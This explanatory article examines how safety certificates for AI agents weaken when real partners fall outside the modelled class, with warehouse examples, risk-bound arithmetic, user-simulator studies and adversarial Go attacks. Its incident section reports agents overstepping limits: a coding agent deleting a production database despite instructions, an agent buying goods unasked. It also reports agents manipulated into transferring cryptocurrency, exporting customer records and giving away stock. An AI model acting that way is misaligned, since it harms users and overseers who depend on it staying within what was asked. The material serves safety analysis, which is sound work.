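# How safety certificates for AI agents weaken when partners behave outside the assumed class

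## What a safety certificate assumes about the people and systems an agent meets

A safety certificate for an AI agent is a statement, backed by a proof or by statistics, that under a list of assumptions a named harm cannot occur or has at most a stated probability. Engineers have long written such statements for industrial machinery, and researchers are now trying to extend them to AI agents, which are programs or robots that choose and carry out actions by themselves. These agents rarely act alone. A delivery robot shares the pavement with pedestrians, and a purchasing program deals with sellers and other programs. Some of the assumptions are therefore about how others behave. These are hard to check because the agent's designer does not write that behaviour or see all of it in advance. If the assumptions are wrong, a weaker conclusion may still hold, and how much weaker depends on how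 they are wrong.

### The terms, and a warehouse vehicle

Take a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. The harm is contact between the vehicle and a person.

A *partner* is any human or AI system whose behaviour affects the outcome and which the certified agent does not control. Here, the partner is the worker in the aisle. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022), a review of work on agents that must cooperate with strangers, explains that an agent may influence what its teammates do but cannot change the way they respond. An actor's way of responding is its *policy*, a rule, possibly random, that gives its next action from what it has seen so far. The rule need not be written down. For example, a worker who stops nine times in ten when a vehicle is near has a policy.

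No designer knows every worker's policy, so the certificate applies to a *partner class*, which is a set of partner policies or a distribution over them. An *encounter* is one meeting between the vehicle and a worker, and the *horizon*, T, is its length in steps. The *certified risk*, δ, is the upper bound on the probability of harm per encounter when the partner is in the class. The site operator separately sets the *tolerated risk*, τ, which is the highest probability of harm per encounter that the operator accepts.

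For the warehouse vehicle, T = 100, δ = 0.001 and τ = 0.01. These values keep the arithmetic simple but are unrealistic, because at 1,000 encounters a day they allow one expected contact a day under the certificate and ten under the operator's limit. Industrial safety engineers work with far smaller numbers. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rate of roughly one dangerous failure per billion hours for the detection part of a Siemens emergency-stop system. But that rate covers only failures of the emergency-stop device itself, not the conduct of the person near the machine.

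The operator would still accept the true risk if it were ten times the certified risk. Whether that margin is enough matters under *misspecification*, when the real partner, or the real mix of partners, is outside the assumed class.

### A conditional statement

Written out, the certificate for the vehicle has the form

partner's policy in the class ⇒ Pr(harm within T steps) ≤ δ.

Software engineers call this form an assume–guarantee contract. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines one as a pair (A, G), where A lists assumptions about a component's inputs and G lists guarantees about its outputs. A valid implementation satisfies A ⇒ G, and a valid environment satisfies A. The designer can prove that the component satisfies A ⇒ G before deployment, but nobody can confirm assumptions about an environment until that environment is fixed. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016)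 make this point in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* and propose software that checks the assumptions while the component runs.

Safety guarantees proposed for AI systems also depend on assumptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), every safety guarantee is relative to a model of the world, which must include any partners the agent will meet. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, recommends probabilistic wording for agents that act randomly, for example that the probability of reading data without authentication is below 0.01. It found only one study in its collection that treated safety probabilistically. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attaches a probability to each contract in a chain and treats every guarantee further down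 the chain as invalid if the system operates outside the certified conditions.

The statement "If the worker is one of the modelled ones, the risk is at most 0.001" remains true when someone rides a bicycle down the aisle, because in logic a conditional with a false condition is true. But it implies nothing about the cyclist's risk, which might be 0.0001 or 0.9. We know only that the risk is a probability between 0 and 1. This is a *vacuous bound*, meaning that it is true but rules out no possible level of risk. Misspecification removes a reason for confidence, but it is not in itself evidence of danger.

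In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of assumptions in the control and verification of physical systems, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish abstract guarantees, which are facts about a model, from operational guarantees, which are facts about a machine at work. The two are often conflated, but an abstract guarantee carries over to the machine only when the assumptions hold.

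An agent built automatically from a specification may stop working when an assumption fails, because the specification no longer requires anything of it. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) lay out the four combinations of an assumption that holds or fails with a guarantee that holds or fails. Only one counts as an error, the case where the assumption holds but the guarantee fails. In their example, a flight control system must work when fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, the system may stop serving all of them and still meet its specification.

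An agent can itself cause its partners to behave outside the assumed class. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. In the warehouse, if the class contains only workers who walk and the vehicle startles people into running, the certificate's condition no longer holds, so a later contact does not contradict the certificate. Anyone certifying an agent should therefore also check that it does not push its partners out of the class.

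### Four ways to specify the class

The simplest class is a finite list. According to Mirsky and colleagues, many methods for cooperating with strangers assume that every new teammate follows one of a set of policies, called types. Experts write the types by hand, or researchers learn them from data or train a population of artificial partners. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of warehouse robots from different makers, some cautious and some reckless. Its algorithm assigns each teammate the listed type that makes the teammate's logged actions most likely, even if no type fits well. A wrong type does little harm in this method, because it makes the estimate of the agent's performance noisier without biasing it. The statistical guarantee depends on teammates behaving as they did in the logs rather than on the types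 being correct. A method that plans directly against the listed types lacks this protection.

A class can also be a family with parameters. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, describe each user by a parameter θ that fixes both preferences and behaviour, such as a driver's taste for scenic routes. They prove that an agent with a fixed policy that does not know θ can do arbitrarily worse than an agent that does. If the agent estimates θ, its loss of reward has a bound with one term proportional to the error in the estimate and another proportional to the square root of that error, so the bound shrinks to zero as the estimate approaches the truth. The proof assumes that some θ in the family describes the user, so it gives no bound for users outside the family.

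Machinery engineers often prefer a limit on permitted actions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of standard 13855 from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how far from a hazard a protective device must stand. One such device is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one. Ding and colleagues give the calculation as approach speed times stopping time, plus an allowance for reach, with walking speed fixed at 1,600 millimetres per second. A machine that takes half a second to stop thus needs 800 millimetres plus the allowance. The calculation does not depend on why or how often a person walks towards the machine. However, the standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. The prescribed method includes checking that the application meets these assumptions.

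Finally, a designer can record encounters with real partners and calibrate the agent on the recordings. The class is then the population that was recorded, and the assumption is that future partners come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues use this "no distribution shift" assumption as their worked example, and note that the confidence attached to a calibrated monitor cannot be trusted once the assumption fails. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) similarly uses ordinary logs to bound the risk that a software agent causes irreversible harm, and explicitly treats the bound as vacuous in situations that the logs cover too thinly. This is good practice because it makes the limits of the data part of the certificate.

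If a certificate assumes a set of partner policies, δ has to hold for each policy in the set. If it assumes a distribution over policies, δ may hold only on average. An average risk of 0.001 could mean that 99 out of 100 workers face no risk and one faces a risk of 0.1 in every encounter.

### FormIDEAble, a guarantee built on a model of people

Explicit models of human behaviour are uncommon in this literature. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. More than half of their labels concerned the mathematical model of the system, while human behaviour was one of several labels that each made up less than 6 percent. They excluded research on human–machine interaction, so the true share for human behaviour is probably higher.

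*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) models people explicitly. In its example, a rescue robot in a burning or collapsed building finds a person who has fallen and must either ask a nearby survivor to help or call one of the few professional responders. The survivor may refuse. The paper draws on social identity theory, which holds that people who come to see themselves as members of one group are more willing to help each other. A predictor uses observable traits of the survivor and the victim to estimate the probability that the survivor feels this shared identity.

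That probability goes into a formal model in which the robot chooses its actions, people respond at random with the estimated probabilities, and time and cost accumulate. A solver then searches for the robot policy with the lowest expected cost among those that meet a safety condition:

minimise E[cost] subject to Pr(goal reached and cost ≤ B) ≥ p.

The goal might be that the victim receives help, B the maximum response time, and p the required probability. According to the paper, any decision made under the resulting policy meets the safety requirements "under the assumptions encoded in the model".

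Lestingi and colleagues tested the formal model's predictions of whether help would arrive in time against 4,000 runs of a separately developed evacuation simulator. At least 93 percent of the predictions that help would come in time were right, and the model predicted at least 94 percent of the cases in which it did. The experiment shows that a small formal model can stand in for a larger simulation. But it leaves the partner class almost untested, because the predictor had learned from 100 runs of the same simulator and so faced the same kind of survivors in the test. Lestingi and colleagues list as a threat to validity that simulated survivors may not resemble real ones, and they leave to future work how errors in predicted identity affect the guarantee.

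Suppose, as a made-up example, that the required probability of success is p = 0.9 and that asking a survivor works exactly when the survivor agrees. With a predicted agreement rate of 0.95, the plan passes the check. But if only 70 percent of people agree in a real fire, the plan succeeds only 70 percent of the time, even though the solver made no mistake.

### Five ways for the class to be wrong

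In the warehouse example, the simplest error is a *missing type* of partner. The designer modelled only employees on foot, but then a visiting lorry driver who does not know the floor markings walks in, or a second supplier's robot starts work. The figure of 0.001 does not apply to either of them.

The assumed class can also include everyone the agent meets but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the risk per encounter is 0.0005 for experienced workers and 0.0055 for new ones, and the designer assumed nine experienced workers for every new one. The average risk is then 0.001, as certified. If half the staff are new in December, the average rises to 0.003, which is three times the certified risk but still below the tolerated 0.01. A certificate that guarantees δ for each worker separately avoids this error.

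*Small deviations at every step* are harder to notice. A worker moves almost as the model predicts but hesitates a little less often at each crossing. Comparing any single moment with the model would reveal almost nothing, but the differences can add up over the 100 steps of an encounter. All the workers on a site may deviate slightly in this way.

Some *partners react to the agent*. Some reactions are harmless, because a policy can include stepping aside when a vehicle comes near. The problem arises when people change their policy because of how the agent behaves. For their derivation, Zorzi and colleagues have to assume that the teammates' choices do not depend on the agent's policy and stay the same after data collection. But warehouse workers who learn that the vehicle always brakes may begin to cross closer in front of it, and recordings from the first week would no longer describe their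 behavior. People can also become too compliant. Lestingi and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept following rescue robots after seeing them make mistakes.

The last group are *partners who seek the agent's weak points*. Research on ad hoc teamwork excludes them by definition, since Mirsky and colleagues list a common objective among the field's basic assumptions. Averages over ordinary behaviour are nearly worthless against an adversary. A sequence of movements that defeats the vehicle's sensors might occur by accident once in a million encounters, but someone who has found it can use it in every encounter. Only a bound that covers everything the partner is able to do helps here. The separation distance for machinery, for example, holds for anyone who walks, whatever their intention, but not for someone who sprints.

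The boundaries between these errors depend partly on how the designer defines the class. If the designer adds cyclists, the problem changes from a missing type to a question of proportions, but the designer then has to model cyclists. Quantifying the weakened guarantee also requires different extra knowledge for each error.

| Error in the class | What the operator needs to know | Tool that fits |
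|---|---|---|
| Missing type | The outside share s: the fraction of encounters with partners outside the class | A bound weighted by s; fallback obligations for when an outsider appears |
| Wrong proportions | By what factor real frequencies may differ from modelled ones | A sensitivity parameter Λ that caps this factor |
| Small deviations at every step | The per-step distance ε: the largest difference in action probabilities at any one step | A bound that grows with ε and T |
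| Partners who react | How far behaviour shifts when the agent's policy changes | Wider safety margins, with fresh calibration after each change |
| Partners who seek weak points | What the partner is able to do at all | A worst-case minimum that holds against every partner |

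## How far real partners have been found to differ from modelled ones

The warehouse operator could accept a true risk ten times the certified one. Some of the most direct evidence on whether real partners raise the risk that much comes from language-model agents that serve customers by chat. Researchers have also found that agents in a cooking game score lower with new partners, and that prediction regions miss more pedestrians once the pedestrians react to a robot.

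### Simulated customers and real people

Developers often test a customer-service agent on simulated customers, because recruiting people for every test is slow and expensive. The simulator is a second language model given a written role, such as a shopper who wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. If a certificate is based on such tests, the simulator is its assumed partner class, even if nobody states this.

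τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent looks up orders or bookings and changes them in a database, and it must follow the company's policies. A run counts as a success only if the database ends in exactly the specified state and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first varied only the model that simulated the customer. The agent, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, completed 67.0 percent of the retail tasks when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may be the more capable customer, or its training data may have included the test tasks; the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

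The researchers then replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from no successes to five. The simulated success rate on the set was therefore 50 percent by construction, compared with 45.2 percent for the American participants.

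The average difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, its success rate fell from 60 percent with the simulator to 39.0 percent with Americans. Across the countries, the agent also succeeded more often on easy tasks with the simulator than with people.

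Part of the gain on the hardest tasks may come from how they were selected. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the lowest group probably included some tasks that the agent could already solve occasionally. Selection is a harder explanation to apply to the fall from 60 to 39 percent. The average over all retail tasks was about 68 percent, so chance in the selection would more likely have raised the second result.

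To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues averaged the absolute gaps:

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − mᵢ|.

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, mᵢ is its success rate with the simulator at that level, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The groups from outside the United States include only people aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Tasks completed (%) | Average gap E (percentage points) |
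|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |

The difference between the two American dialects was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not. The gap between the dialects grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent completed 52.1 percent of tasks for speakers of the standard dialect and 33.4 percent for speakers of the other dialect, although the second group had only 22 members. The study recruited only White speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of the other, so it cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

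A certificate can be wrong when its tests represent groups of customers in the wrong proportions. The simulator's average success rate of 50 percent was nearly right for one group of Americans and 11 points too high for the other. A company whose customers came mainly from the second group would see many more failures than its tests predicted, even if no individual customer behaved unusually.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 retail and airline tasks with 451 people in the United States and with 31 user simulators. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent, which overestimates its success with people by about 14 points.

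Differences in the conversations may explain this. When people played the customer, 29 percent of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent when GPT-4o did. People often gave information only when the agent asked for it, whereas simulators volunteered it at the start. People also got annoyed, while simulators apologised and suggested something else. One product return took eight turns with a person and three with the GPT-4o simulator.

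Seshadri and colleagues found a related difference when they read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulators. Tests on simulators therefore draw attention to an agent's own mistakes and away from its trouble with vague or half-followed instructions.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the resemblance between simulators and people in a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: style of communication, the way customers give information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates, and the sixth compares the ratings that customers give afterwards. Each behavioural score averages several features, and for each feature the formula is

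100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H the human one. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored from 46.9 to 67.2, below the best general models. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role instructions, not to greater realism. A simulator can therefore also underestimate how often an agent succeeds with people, and a low success rate in testing does not prove that the test was realistic.

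Better instructions do not easily make simulators behave more like people. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. In the other study, a request to be less polite moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

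### From failed tasks to harm

Both studies mainly measured whether the agent completed a task, whereas a safety certificate is about harm. A failed task may be harmless, for instance when the agent forgets to mention a price. τ-bench's automatic score is also an unreliable guide to whether customers got what they wanted. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations scored as failures, and judged a third of those scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

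The nearest thing to a measure of harm is Seshadri and colleagues' count of conversations in which the agent took an action the task did not call for. It did so in 5.6 percent of conversations with the simulator and in 7.6 to 13.3 percent of those with the various groups of people, or 1.4 to 2.4 times as often. A tenfold margin would easily cover this difference if an unneeded action were the named harm and 5.6 percent the certified risk. But the ratio comes from a common and mostly minor error, made with cooperative people, and nothing in the data suggests that it would be the same for a rare and serious error.

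The samples are also too small to check a low certified risk directly. If n independent encounters pass without harm, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 3/n. Zhou and colleagues analysed 495 human conversations. Even if none had contained harm, the upper limit would be about 0.006, six times the warehouse vehicle's δ of 0.001. Confirming that δ would take about 3,000 harmless encounters with people from the right population.

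The participants were also playing customers from written roles, with no money or parcel of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. This may have removed some of the people who were least like the simulators. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, six of which a researcher would have kept. The study's figures may therefore understate how much a deployed agent's customers differ from simulated ones.

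The two studies show that a simulator is a poor default for the partner class, and that its errors vary with the simulator, the task and the population. They do not give a per-step distance ε. The User-Sim Index compares averages over whole populations, whereas ε compares the probabilities of the next action in the same situation. A large distance may also be harmless. For example, people and simulators differ greatly in politeness, but an extra "please" seldom changes what the agent does to the database.

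### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

The people in these experiments had no reason to look for the agent's weak points. Research on the board game Go shows what can happen when a partner looks for them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the research began, learned by playing against itself, so its partner class was roughly opponents that play like KataGo.

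In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves but had no access to its weights. During a game they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

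So they trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, at a search setting that made KataGo much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games.

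The same adversary loses to human amateurs. It is a weak player that happens to do what KataGo cannot handle, so KataGo's results against strong opponents did not predict its results against this one. In game theory, an agent's *exploitability* is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against it than against perfect play. A search for adversaries can prove that exploitability is at least a certain size, but not that it is small.

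KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on this estimate would have reacted too late. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which is normally decisive.

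In December 2022 KataGo's developers began including positions from the cyclic attack in a small share of its training games. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo was now searching more deeply. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested three broader defences, each against newly trained adversaries.

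| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Search steps per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, version of December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, another adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

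The defences helped. The adversary that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when the defended program used 4,096 steps, and protecting against any fixed attack took little computing power. But that adversary had needed less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, and a human would find them no harder to answer than the original. Adding known attackers to the partner class therefore repaired the program's play against those attackers but had limited benefit against new ones.

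Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness, because it also appeared in a different type of network. In self-play, a program only meets opponents that reason as it does. Go should have been a favourable case because the rules are fixed, the possible moves are few compared with what a customer can type, and the programs far surpass people in ordinary play. However, the attackers could practise against a frozen copy for as long as they liked, and the operator of a private system can make such practice harder.

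In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one without using this kind of attack. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a head start of two stones and won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), was not allowed to calculate while Shin was thinking. The match shows how an excellent player fares against KataGo with a head start, but it is little evidence of how KataGo would handle opponents who play strangely on purpose.

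A month later Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing senseless moves, even after giving the programs nine stones. 三言财经 reported the remark in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). It fits the earlier experiments, but it is not a test of the current programs.

### Incidents with deployed agents

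Records of real incidents cover agents in use, with partners no researcher selected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure between people and agents. In the most common type, with 261 cases, an agent went beyond what the user had asked for. In 224 cases people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 152 an error went unnoticed until it had affected something else.

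The taxonomy classifies what broke down between the agent and the people around it. It does not record whether the designers had foreseen how those people would behave, so we have to judge that from the case descriptions.

Many of the failures began with an ordinary request. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database although the user had told it to change nothing. Any sensible partner class would include these users, so a certificate that ruled out such harm would have been false even with a better model of users.

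In other incidents the partner's conduct was central. Within sixteen hours of its release in 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was producing racist messages because users had fed it abusive ones. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business persuaded the Claude agent in charge to set prices to zero and give away stock, until the business went broke. These cases also show a limit of bounds that cover only one encounter at a time. Tay and the vending agent carried the effects of earlier conversations into later ones, so several minor encounters could add up to a failure.

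Some partners were attackers. One gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive instructions to make it transfer cryptocurrency worth about $106,200. At a financial services firm, a request worded as routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records. That request looked normal, which is a problem for defining a partner class by what requests look like. A limit on how many records the agent could export would have capped the loss regardless of who was asking.

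The driver in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of a partner who reacts to the agent. The driver had used the Autopilot system regularly for months. On the last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The designers had foreseen inattention and built in warnings, but their assumption that a warning would end it seems to have been wrong. Months of good performance by the system had probably made that assumption less accurate.

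These examples should not be turned into a rate. Wang, Zhu and colleagues stress that public databases over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and that their counts do not show how common each failure is in use. Their search also missed cases. In a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests roughly 230 missed cases among all 2,775 such records. Above all, the databases do not count the encounters in which nothing went wrong. The outside share s is a fraction of all encounters, so an operator has to log the uneventful ones as well to measure it.

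## When a known share of partners is outside the class

Suppose the warehouse operator logs every encounter for a month and finds that 2 percent involved people the designer never modelled, such as visiting drivers and cyclists. The certificate limits the risk to δ = 0.001 for the other 98 percent of encounters but sets no limit for the 2 percent. The operator can therefore calculate a range for the overall risk, but not its exact value.

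Economists call this *partial identification*, which means finding the range of values that the data and assumptions allow, rather than a single estimate. Charles Manski developed much of the method, starting with surveys that had missing answers.

### Surveys with missing answers

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a review of the field, begins with Manski's original example. A researcher interviews a random sample of homeless people and wants to know what fraction of them have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher finds 80 out of 100 and 40 of these have a home. The fraction for the whole sample could then be anything from 40 percent, if none of the missing 20 has a home, to 60 percent, if all of them do. The range is limited because the outcome has a smallest and a largest possible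 value, a restriction that Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, was the first to study for this purpose.

Researchers can get a single figure instead of a range by assuming that the missing people resemble the ones they found, which gives exactly 50 percent. Molinari notes that researchers cannot use the data to refute this assumption, because the data contain nothing about how the missing people fared. A larger sample does not narrow the range. With 8,000 people found out of 10,000, it is still 20 points wide. It narrows only if the researcher finds a larger fraction of the people or adds an assumption. Stronger assumptions make the conclusions less believable, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

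### The bound when nothing is known about outsiders

In the warehouse, the outsiders take the place of the missing people. Let R be the overall probability of harm per encounter, R_in the probability with partners in the class and R_out the probability with partners outside it. Then

R = (1 − s) R_in + s R_out.

The certificate gives R_in ≤ δ, and R_out can be anything up to 1. Therefore

R ≤ (1 − s)δ + s.

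This bound has the same form as the upper bound that *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives for any event with missing outcomes, which adds the entire missing share to the part that the data show. With s = 0.02, the bound is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 0.021, roughly twice the tolerated risk of 0.01. The operator cannot guarantee a lower risk without further information. The true risk would equal the bound if modelled workers faced a risk of exactly δ and every encounter with an outsider ended in contact. The lower end of the range is zero, because δ is only an upper limit.

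Statisticians call such a mixture a *contamination model*. In 1964 Peter Huber used it to describe measurements when a known fraction of them could be arbitrary errors, and looked for estimates that such errors could not ruin. Here the outsiders' behaviour is the arbitrary part.

The *breakdown value* is the smallest departure from the assumptions at which the bound no longer stays within the tolerated risk. Setting the bound equal to τ and solving for s gives

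s* = (τ − δ) / (1 − δ) = 0.009 / 0.999 ≈ 0.9 percent.

At 1,000 encounters a day, that is about nine encounters with outsiders. The bound still holds for larger shares, but if half of all encounters are with outsiders, it only guarantees that the risk is at most 0.5005, which is no use to an operator who tolerates 0.01.

The breakdown value cannot exceed τ, however good the certificate is. If the designer removed all risk from encounters with modelled workers, δ would be zero, but the breakdown value would rise only from 0.9 to 1 percent. Past a certain point, making the vehicle safer with modelled partners helps very little unless something also changes for partners outside the class.

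The share s is of encounters, not people, so a visiting driver who crosses the aisle twenty times counts twenty times. The bound also requires δ to hold for the actual mix of modelled partners. In the earlier example, half the staff were new in December and the average risk with modelled workers rose to 0.003, which would lower the breakdown value to 0.7 percent.

### When outsiders can cause only limited harm

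It is extreme to assume that every encounter with an outsider ends in contact, since most cyclists also try not to hit things. If harm occurs with probability at most h in an encounter with an outsider, the bound becomes

R ≤ (1 − s)δ + sh,

and for h above τ the breakdown value becomes (τ − δ) / (h − δ). If h is no higher than τ, the bound stays within the tolerated risk even if every partner is an outsider.

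| Highest risk with an outsider (h) | Bound on overall risk when s = 2% | Breakdown value for s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 9.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.0014 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | none |

Even a crude limit helps a lot. Engineers might add a separate sensor that stops the vehicle for anything in its path, and show that it prevents contact in at least nine out of ten encounters, whatever the person does. The sensor would be far too unreliable as the only protection, but it would give h = 0.1 and raise the breakdown value tenfold.

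The limit h on harm from outsiders is hard to justify. Manski separates assumptions about the missing outcomes, which the data cannot refute, from assumptions about the whole population, which the data can sometimes refute. While the operator has records only of modelled partners, h is an assumption of the first kind. Once the operator also records what happens with outsiders, a handful of contacts could show that h = 0.1 was too low.

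### Outsiders in the test records

So far we have assumed that δ is correct for partners in the class. But if the designer estimated it from recordings, some of them may be wrong or show people outside the class. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) derived what can still be inferred from such recordings if the share of bad ones has a known upper limit.

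The answer depends on how the errors arise. With *contaminated* data, whether a record is bad has nothing to do with the true value that should have been there, so the good records still represent the population. With *corrupted* data, errors may affect any records, including precisely those with unusual true values. Let q be the observed frequency of some event and b the largest possible share of bad records. The true frequency then lies in these ranges, cut off at 0 and 1:

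contaminated: from (q − b)/(1 − b) to q/(1 − b)

corrupted: from q − b to q + b.

An earlier version of the work, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), applies both to 1989 household incomes in the United States. The Census Bureau had no interview for 4.5 percent of the sampled households and incomplete answers from up to 7.6 percent more. It filled the gaps with its own estimates, so up to 12.1 percent of the records could be wrong. In the published figures, 51.5 percent of households had an income below $30,000. The true share was between 44.8 and 58.6 percent if the data were contaminated, and between 39.4 and 63.6 percent if they were corrupted.

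For rare events the difference is much larger. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the warehouse recordings show a contact and that up to 2 percent of the recordings are bad. If the bad ones are visitors misfiled as employees, the data are contaminated. Even if every recorded contact involved a real employee, the risk for employees is at most 0.001/0.98, or 0.00102, barely above the original estimate. If the bad ones are instead employee encounters in which the camera failed, the data are corrupted. A collision can break a camera, so each of these encounters could be an unrecorded contact, and the risk could be as high as 0.021. Anyone who calibrates a certificate on logs should therefore find out why records are missing or wrong, not just how many.

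Horowitz and Manski cite a textbook on robust statistics that puts gross errors at 1 to 10 percent of routine data. These are measurement errors, so the figure doesn't estimate s, the share of partners outside the class. Still, a site that can tolerate only 0.9 percent is below even the low end of that range.

### How the operator can find out the share

The operator could pick encounters at random and check whether each partner belonged to the class. If the outside share is s, the probability that n independent picks include no outsider is (1 − s)ⁿ. When that probability is 5 percent, a sample without outsiders supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the share is below s. The required sample is

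n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s),

which is about 331 partners for the breakdown value of 0.9 percent.

The operator could instead pick encounters at random and record only whether there was contact. By the same formula, about 299 encounters without contact support a risk below 1 percent. This test needs neither a partner class nor a certificate. It also takes fewer encounters whenever δ is above zero, because the breakdown value is then below the tolerated risk.

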